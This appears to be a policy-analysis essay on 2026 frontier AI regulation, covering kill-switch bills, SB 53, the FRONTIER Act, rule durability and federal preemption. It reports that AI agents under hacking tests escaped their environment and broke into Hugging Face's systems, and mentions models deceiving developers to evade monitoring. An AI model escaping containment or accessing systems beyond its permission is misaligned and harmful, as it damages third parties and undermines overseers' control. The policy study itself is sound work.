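### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills with its usual restrictions reduced. The models, looking for the answers to the test, exploited an unknown flaw in internal software, reached the open internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face said the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch'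 Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

This event comes closer to Birkland's definition than anything before it. It was sudden and new, it did little damage but suggested that worse was possible, and most officials probably learned of it when the public did. Representative Lori Trahan, who had just introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, called it "the latest preview of the catastrophic risk" in a statement to Nextgov/FCW (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026).

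Attention lasted into the autumn. According to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July about the pace of development. Some staff later resigned with public warnings. By mid-September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In November four advocacy groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, relies partly on press reports. It alleges that OpenAI took days to notice the July breach and that companies were investigating thousands of similar events.

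A steady run of incidents fits Birkland's theory poorly, because the theory defines focusing events partly by their rarity. Such a run could keep an issue on the agenda longer, or make each new break-in seem routine.

### The shutdown power comes back

Newer state bills left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CSIS concluded, in an analysis covering the period up to June 2026, that this "kill switch" requirement had lost traction. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House.

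Reps Lieu and Moran presented their kill switch bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach, but the draft that Lieu posted is dated 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), also argues that the bill is needed because the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. Moran had proposed a separate bill on incident reporting in late June. Lieu and Moran therefore used the breach to draw attention to a bill they had already written, as Kingdon thought policy entrepreneurs do.

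The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to write rules within 90 days. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users and shut it down, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, more than the roughly $13.7 million a day taken in by Cedar, the invented company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

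The federal draft would cover a system if its computing cost more than $100 million, the figure in SB 1047, and its operator earned at least $500 million in the previous year, the figure in SB 53. It counts only revenue from the AI system itself, whereas California counts all of a company's revenue. Its harm thresholds are far lower than California's. Unintended conduct by a model would count as an incident if it killed ten people or caused $100 million of damage, and interference with a shutdown instruction would count even if nobody was hurt.

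The federal bill's shutdown power is narrower in other ways. SB 1047's shutdown duty extended to training runs, whereas the federal bill covers only systems that a company offers to others through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights is probably outside it. This addresses critics' 2024 complaint that a shutdown duty would burden open-source developers. In Kingdon's account, proposals that survive tend to be revised to meet objections like this one.

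As written, the bill also might not apply to the Hugging Face breach, the incident its sponsors used to promote it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) pointed out that the breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, because the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", and the unreleased model would still be a problem.

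Attention helped some of the ready-made proposals from 2023 and 2024 much more than others.

| Proposal | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models | OpenAI called for them | No federal support | June order does not authorise them |
| Compute reporting | Biden's order required it | Ended in January | No revival |
| Government tests before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | New name for the testing body | Agreements with three more companies; voluntary access under the June order |
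| Shutdown ability | In SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Lawmakers dropped a disclosure version from SB 53 | Federal bill in committee |
| Outside audits | In SB 1047 | Lawmakers dropped them from SB 53 | Law in Illinois; House bill after the July breach |

Compute reporting failed even though the Commerce Department had already drafted a rule that officials could have revived in 2026. But it was Biden's rule, and the Trump administration had spent a year denouncing his approach. The House bill on audits came from six members, drawn from both parties, and would have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report that Lieu's office republished.

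A policy on the agenda is also still far from becoming law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats agenda setting and adoption as separate questions and asks why governments never adopt some of the policies they take up. In August Lieu said on television that continuing hacks made it urgent to pass the AI Kill Switch bill that year (*'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. By then Democrats had won control of the House from January in the midterms, and on 18 November they had elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber.

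### How AI bills became partisan

Bills with one sponsor from each party are unusual in Congress but were ordinary in early AI policy. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how long this bipartisanship could last. In December 2021 they emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could identify, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They also traced four state AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022.

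Democratic and Republican legislators held similar views on the risks of AI and the need to regulate it, but they differed on how to do so. About 65 per cent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant gap between the parties, and 73 per cent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern (76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans). However, 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less willing than Democrats to expand the government's own AI expertise.

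The sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between them had to reach roughly 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Findings of "no difference" are therefore weak, but the large gaps on regulation are more reliable. Nobody from California or Texas replied, and every answer predates ChatGPT.

The case studies help explain why some bills won votes from both parties. The Republican sponsor of an Idaho bill wanted proof that the software courts use to assess defendants was free of racial bias. After meeting resistance, the sponsor changed the bill to require only that the public could inspect the software, and it passed unanimously. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance pricing pitted ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on party lines. A year later, six academics testified for a Colorado bill limiting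 facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

Jacobson and her colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic of attaching a new issue to whichever policy field has the easiest politics. Each field, or subsystem, such as criminal justice or education, has its own committees, lobbies and habits. The researchers warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accept disclosure to head off stronger rules and Democrats accept it as a start.

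Frontier safety has partly followed this pattern. Its backers framed it around weapons, hacking and disclosure, and kept it separate from hiring, policing and race. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and few legislators voted against it. The June order tied the subject to cybersecurity, which Republicans already cared about. Illinois fits less well. Its law requires an audit, a much stricter demand than disclosure, yet the state's House passed it unanimously.

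Polls could help show whether the public is dividing, but the best-known recent figure comes from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulating AI. Lieu's office cited its finding that 86 per cent of voters, with majorities in both parties, support a guaranteed shutdown capability. The announcement gives neither the question nor the sample size. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose an off switch, and their support for one is weak evidence that they would want Homeland Security to control it. Jacobson and her colleagues cite a 2025 study that found widening party differences over AI governance in general. Both findings could be right if voters agree that a shutdown capability should exist but disagree about who should control it.

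### Does any of this predict anything?

Kingdon's framework is easy to apply after the fact. Any bill's passage can be explained by an open policy window, and any failure by a window that had closed or by nobody joining the streams in time. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) thinks the framework's flexible concepts are both the reason for its popularity and its main weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially.

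Some of its claims can be tested, however. One is that solutions exist before the problems they end up attached to, which the shutdown draft of 13 July clearly confirms. Another is that revived proposals answer the objections that defeated them before, as the federal bill does for open-source models.

More political attention has not reliably brought more law. In 2025, when national politicians cared least about AI safety, Europe finished its Code and California and New York enacted their statutes. Much of this work had begun earlier. The Code filled in an Act whose rules on general-purpose models date from the alarm of 2023, and California's SB 53 grew out of a bill from early 2024. Legislatures and regulators kept working on their own schedules after attention had fallen. In 2026, with attention at its highest, Washington had produced one voluntary order, one use of an existing export power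 and a great many bills.

Punctuated equilibrium has firmer evidence behind it, but that evidence helps little here. Baumgartner and Jones's work with colleagues on public budgets shows that most spending lines change very little from year to year and a few change enormously, with more of both than a bell curve would produce. This pattern holds across large collections of policies and can't be used to predict when any one of them will change sharply. The theory also assumes a long period of stable policy before a sudden change, and before 2023 there was no settled policy on frontier models to overturn.

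Birkland's theory is the easiest of the three to prove wrong, which is a strength. So far, its best case, the July breach, has produced no federal law, while the June order followed the Mythos announcement, which involved no victims. But four months is too short a time to judge the theory. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, even though legislators had already been arguing about its contents for well over a decade.

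## Which rules have lasted, and does the type of rule explain it?

A rule's durability, meaning how long it stays in force and in use, does not simply follow from how formal the rule is. A rule can become law and still be short-lived. Biden's executive order on AI lasted 448 days, and New York lawmakers replaced the text of the RAISE Act 98 days after the governor signed it. But the US AI Safety Institute, which no statute created, has a new name and still tests models.

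### What research says about survival

Presidents can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but they have left about three quarters of the orders issued since 1937 in place. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) covers 1937 to 2013 and uses survival analysis to estimate an order's risk of revocation from its fixed traits and changing political conditions. In Thrower's theory, orders signed while one party holds both the White House and Congress are more likely to be revoked, because the president had less need to compromise. The data broadly supported the theory.

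The effects are modest. An order has about an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. A successor from the other party adds four or five percentage points, and one-party government at the time of signing adds about three. In 1986 Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 obsolete orders at once. These make up about 23 per cent of the revocations in Thrower's data, and the main effects weaken without them.

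Some orders are also harder to undo once carried out. A new president can't easily recover land that the government has sold, for example. Presidents have revoked about 30 per cent of orders that set continuing policy, compared with 21 per cent of those that moved, sold or reassigned public property or staff.

Statutes are harder to cancel, though many change. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, described the main evidence, a study of federal programmes by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing or ending, and a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programmes change or end within a decade. Those that survived the decade were much safer after that. Patashnik also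 cited Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that laws passed by one party alone are more likely to be repealed than bipartisan laws.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after they passed. The reforms that lasted created groups with a stake in keeping them, led firms or consumers to make investments that were hard to reverse, and weakened their opponents. Airline deregulation did all three. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes to suit the deregulated market. Patashnik and Kent Weaver argue that a policy's later troubles are often predictable, especially when its benefits are spread thinly and its costs fall heavily on a few groups.

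States can also drop a policy because it failed somewhere else. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, compared pairs of states from 1997 to 2002, when states were trying out ways to move people from welfare into work. A policy counted as failing if it did not get recipients into jobs, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty. When both states in a pair had a policy and it failed in one, the other was much more likely to abandon it. The effect was stronger when the states were ideologically similar, and when the second state had a more professional legislature, roughly one with full-time members and more staff. In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden made the stronger claim that states learn from failures "only if" their legislatures are highly professional.

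Policy reversals tend to spread slowly. *Policy Reversal and Changing Politics* (Lowry 2005) studied states that began removing dams after decades of building them. Removal spread more gradually than new policies often do and reached more states outside the most active regions. The strongest predictors of removal were a state's finances and whether it had relevant interest groups. Demolishing a dam costs far more than repealing a statute, so the finding about finances may not carry over to AI laws. The slow pace might carry over, because opponents of a state law also have to win separately in each state.

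### Four expectations and the record

This research suggests four expectations for AI rules:

- Executive orders fall when the other party takes power.
- Statutes survive, but legislators amend them, mostly in the early years.
- Duties that match what firms already do last longest, because firms have less reason to fight them.
- Definitions outlast duties, because a definition costs nobody anything until a legislature attaches a duty to it.

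The expectation about definitions is the most speculative, since none of these studies tested it.

| Rule | Vehicle | Adopted | Changed | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Company pledge | September 2023 | Eight revisions; pledge to pause dropped in February 2026 | Thresholds, some firm safeguards, regular risk reports |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | The 10^26 threshold, in three state laws |
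| US AI Safety Institute | Office within an agency | November 2023 | New name and role, June 2025 | Testing agreements, now with five companies |
| Colorado's AI Act | State statute | May 2024 | Delayed August 2025; replaced May 2026 | A narrower law, due to start January 2027 |
| Seoul commitments | Joint pledge | May 2024 | No formal change | Frameworks from 12 of 20 companies by late 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU regulation | June 2024 | Delayed July 2026 | The main duties, with later dates |
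| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | EU regulation | June 2024 | No delay | The duties, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | January 2025 | Withdrawal announced May 2025 | No enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | September 2025 | OpenAI asked for changes, August 2026 | The act, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | December 2025 | Rewritten March 2026 | The 10^26 threshold, frameworks, 72-hour deadline |
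| Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | June 2026 | None | Voluntary testing before release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | July 2026 | None | First duties due January 2027 |

### Executive orders and agency rules

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on the first day of his second term, as one would expect from the research. But Biden had left in place two AI orders from Trump's first term, a 2019 order promoting AI research and a 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI. Neither order imposed duties on AI companies.

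Biden's 2023 order should have had a small advantage because Republicans controlled the House when he signed it, and orders signed under divided government tend to last longer. But his opponents had promised during the campaign to repeal it, which made revoking it politically valuable whatever it contained. The reporting duty was also easy to undo because it depended on the government continuing to ask for information.

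In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A final agency rule is supposed to be safer than an order because it takes longer to withdraw, but the longer process gave this rule little protection because officials stopped using it before they had formally removed it.

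### How the AI Safety Institute survived

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency. The institute could not compel companies to do anything. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It then tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart.

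The US AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable after Trump took office. No statute had established it, its first director left in February 2025, and its name included the word "safety", which the new administration disliked. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

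The center kept much of the institute's work. It remained in NIST and continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks from hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems and to resist what he called burdensome regulation by other governments. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models in performance and security.

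According to CSIS, the center now has testing agreements with five companies, up from two under Biden. However, the June 2026 order gave the main role to the National Security Agency, not the center.

The institute had the weakest legal basis of any government body or rule in the table, yet it outlasted the order that dominated AI policy when the institute opened. One likely reason is that it required little of companies and offered them expert testing and a single point of contact in government. *Persistent Unilateral Action* suggests a wider explanation with a formal model in which a sympathetic president's action can start a feedback loop that softens opposition from interest groups, so that the policy lasts. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI fit that account, because neither company had to be persuaded again in 2025. A simpler explanation is that any administration worried about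 hacking and China would want people who can test models.

### Statutes that changed before they started

Colorado's AI Act, signed by Governor Jared Polis on 17 May 2024, covered AI systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It is not a frontier safety law. It required developers and businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them.

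Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before the act had taken effect, they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the required assessments but keeps notices to the people affected.

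The act showed all of Patashnik's warning signs. Its costs fell on thousands of identifiable businesses, while the people it would have protected were scattered and mostly didn't know that software was being used to evaluate them. Nobody had yet received a benefit they would fight to keep. Each delay gave opponents more time and left supporters without any results to cite.

The EU also amended its AI Act just before a deadline. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems, as distinct from the general-purpose models they are built on, apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. These rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline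 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 as planned. If anything, it strengthened the AI Office by putting that office in charge of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

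Statutes have therefore mostly survived, but legislators have changed them much faster than Berry, Burden and Howell's results would suggest. By December 2026 the five statutes in the table had existed for a combined total of about seven years. If each statute had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of being changed in a given year, the most likely number of changes over that time would be zero. Lawmakers substantially changed three of the five, and changed Colorado's twice.

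Part of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. Berry and his colleagues studied federal programmes, many of which pay money to recipients who defend them. New York's rewrite was also a condition of the governor's signature, so it is better seen as the last stage of adoption than as erosion. Even without New York, three changes in about six years is a high rate. AI statutes seem most vulnerable to change between signing and taking effect, when companies expect costs and nobody has benefited yet. The New York and Illinois laws are both in that period now.

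### Duties and definitions

Duties that resemble what companies already do have mostly survived when lawmakers rewrote the rules. New York kept the duty to publish a safety framework, which the largest developers already met, and dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. Colorado kept its notice requirements and dropped formal assessments.

But company practice can disappear, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did. The EU Code's version of that pledge is still in place. California's approach protects less against such reversals, because a large developer can lawfully reduce much of its duty by publishing a weaker framework, as long as it still covers the required topics.

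If Patashnik is right, laws last when someone other than the people who wrote them wants to keep them. SB 53 has created few such defenders so far. Large developers have written compliance documents, but they could easily abandon these. Illinois's law may create more defenders, because its yearly audits will give auditing firms an income that depends on it. A company that has paid for audits may also want its rivals to keep paying for them.

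The 10^26 threshold is the best example of a definition outlasting a duty. It survived both the end of federal compute reporting and New York's rewrite, partly because it is easy to copy. Other definitions have been less stable. New York replaced its training-cost test with a company-revenue test, and Colorado abandoned the "high-risk" system category that its first act was based on. Definitions seem to last when other laws use the same ones, because legislators then have a reason to keep them.

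### Vehicle or content?

The record is too small to show that the type of rule determines how long it lasts. It contains twelve rules, the oldest just over three years old, while research on federal programmes treats the whole first decade as the risky period. Even if every AI statute had survived unchanged, the statutes' seven years of combined experience would be a weak basis for predicting what happens in the 2030s.

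The legal form of these rules is also hard to separate from their strictness. The federal duty to report training runs came in an executive order, while the milder duty to publish a framework came in state statutes. Either the form or the strictness could explain why the statutes lasted and the order did not. Politics could also explain it, since the White House changed parties after Biden's order, whereas none of the three states with frontier laws has had a comparable change since passing them.

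The EU AI Act offers a better comparison because its duties on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models have the same legal form. They also had the same institutions behind them and the same political climate in 2026. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties but left the general-purpose model duties alone, so legal form can't explain the difference.

The content of the rules can probably explain the difference, though in more than one way. The high-risk duties affect a great many companies, including small ones, whereas few companies build general-purpose models and fewer still build ones with systemic risk. The Code of Practice was also ready before the Commission began to enforce the model rules, while the standards for high-risk systems were not. Either difference would make a delay to the high-risk duties more likely.

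Colorado and California offer a looser comparison, since both passed statutes under Democratic governors. Colorado's act covered thousands of businesses and never took effect, while California's puts heavier duties on a handful of very large ones and has applied since January 2026. This also suggests that a rule's survival depends heavily on how many organisations it burdens and whether they can already comply. The type of rule still affects how quickly it can end. Trump cancelled Biden's order in a day, while opponents of Colorado's act needed two years.

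No government has yet dropped a frontier AI rule because it failed in another state, so Volden's finding hasn't been tested on these rules. California, New York and Illinois all have full-time legislatures, which suggests that they would notice a failure in one another's laws, and California may already have had one.

### In force, but in use?

A law can remain in force without affecting anyone. SB 53's clearest test in its first year was OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved about 700 AI agents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators, not through the state's reporting system.

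The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the act's high thresholds for casualties or damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if it involves a materially higher catastrophic risk. A large break-in that hurt nobody could therefore fall outside the definition.

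SB 1047, which was vetoed, might have covered this case. The bill counted a model acting on its own as a safety incident if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener called the veto a mistake.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* on 24 August. In Patashnik's theory, a former opponent's change of side is a good sign for a law's survival. But OpenAI also had an obvious reason to appear cooperative, because its own models had broken into another company a month earlier. Its request came late in the 2026 legislative session, which ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign bills (WilmerHale, *California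 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. That could mean that companies are complying, that the attorney general is investigating quietly, or that nobody is checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted the last of these in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also quoted Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

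The bill text published by the law firm Sidley exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. Until the state publishes its first summaries, due from January 2027, outsiders can't tell whether the Office of Emergency Services has received many reports or none.

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) still described basic questions as choices for California to make, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The paper treats the act mainly as a way to generate evidence for later laws. By that standard, the Hugging Face case was useful even though the law didn't cover it, because it showed legislators where the definition was too narrow.

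Europe's AI Office has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider, and if these don't show whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can follow, after the provider has had a chance to respond.

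No fine or withdrawal order under these powers is publicly known either, but the powers had existed for only four months by December 2026. An investigation that began with a request for documents in August could easily still be under way. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so the office's reach is still incomplete.

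## What happens to state rules if Congress passes a federal law?

California's frontier AI law is in force, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could override all three with one statute, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would replace the state rules with federal rules much like them.

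### Three kinds of preemption

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject, and courts decide how much the clause covers. In conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state rule even without such a clause if a company can't obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state rules. The usual example is the radiation safety of nuclear power plants.

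If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and included no preemption clause, New York's 72-hour deadline would probably survive, because a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both laws. A clause barring state rules on incident reporting would end New York's deadline, even if companies could easily meet both.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, while a ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules. The Clean Air Act contains both. States may limit factory pollution more strictly than the federal government does, but only California may write its own standards for new cars, and only with federal permission. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, compares her draft AI bill with this act because federal and state officials would share enforcement. The draft would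 set a ceiling for every state, like the car provisions without the exception for California.

California's SB 53 also sets a ceiling by stopping the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Do state laws make a federal law more likely?

In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how anti-smoking laws spread from American cities to states between 1975 and 2000. City laws could build momentum for a state law, which they called a snowball effect, or satisfy enough of the demand that state legislators felt free to do nothing, which they called a pressure valve effect. City laws helped bring about state laws where the legislature was highly professional or health advocates were strong, and tended to reduce pressure for them where neither was true.

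Congress has full-time members and large staffs, and AI safety groups lobby it hard, so the study suggests a snowball effect. The main House bills borrow state provisions, which fits that. But members were also reacting to events. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced it, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). State laws may have supplied the text of a bill that members would have wanted anyway. No federal frontier statute has passed, so a pressure valve effect remains possible.

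Smoking laws also show that a snowball can leave the governments that started it with less power to regulate. Tobacco companies lobbied for weak state laws that barred stricter city laws, and several states passed them.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Senate negotiators cut the period to five years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

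On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered onerous, and put some of those states' federal broadband money at risk.

Neither legal argument is easy to make against a law like SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. There was also no federal statute on frontier safety for a state law to conflict with. By December 2026 the task force had not removed any of the three frontier laws, and New York and Illinois had enacted theirs after Trump signed the order.

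The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, to let them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, and not to create a new federal AI regulator.

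On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and preempt others, such as a California law on publishing summaries of training data. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between these two groups of laws.

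The two sponsors reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more members from each party. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays an account from Senate aides and others close to the talks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were considering requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court.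 The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own frontier AI framework in the autumn. The libertarian Cato Institute gave it a mixed review. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it preempted state law.

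On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions may change some clauses in the July bill.

| Proposal | Taken from state law | Added | State rules displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Most AI regulation, for ten years, later five |
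| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frameworks, transparency reports, 15-day incident reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits | Licensed verifiers, reporting every six months; daily penalties | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports, yearly audits, registration | Federal minimum standards for frameworks; licensed verifiers for the largest firms; emergency power over models | "New" duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
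| Senate draft, September 2026 | No text; the duty of care resembles the one in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Power to block releases | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public |

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' 10^26 threshold and their casualty and damage figures, but changes the test of company size. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This test would cover some well-funded laboratories that SB 53's revenue test misses because they have few customers. Birch, the invented start-up with $200 million in annual revenue, would be a large developer under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI. It would then have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit, and no state requires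 it to do either.

The bill also addresses the vague commitments that the state laws let developers make. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge both whether they had kept their commitments and whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

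"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that this leaves the first decision on releasing a dangerous model to the company that profits from it. A verifier checks the company's judgement, but only for firms in the top tier. The standard is also hard to apply consistently, because an auditor who expects a model to speed up medical research could accept a risk that another auditor would not.

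Incident reports under the federal bill would cover more than they do in California. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody is hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below SB 53's threshold, would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term.

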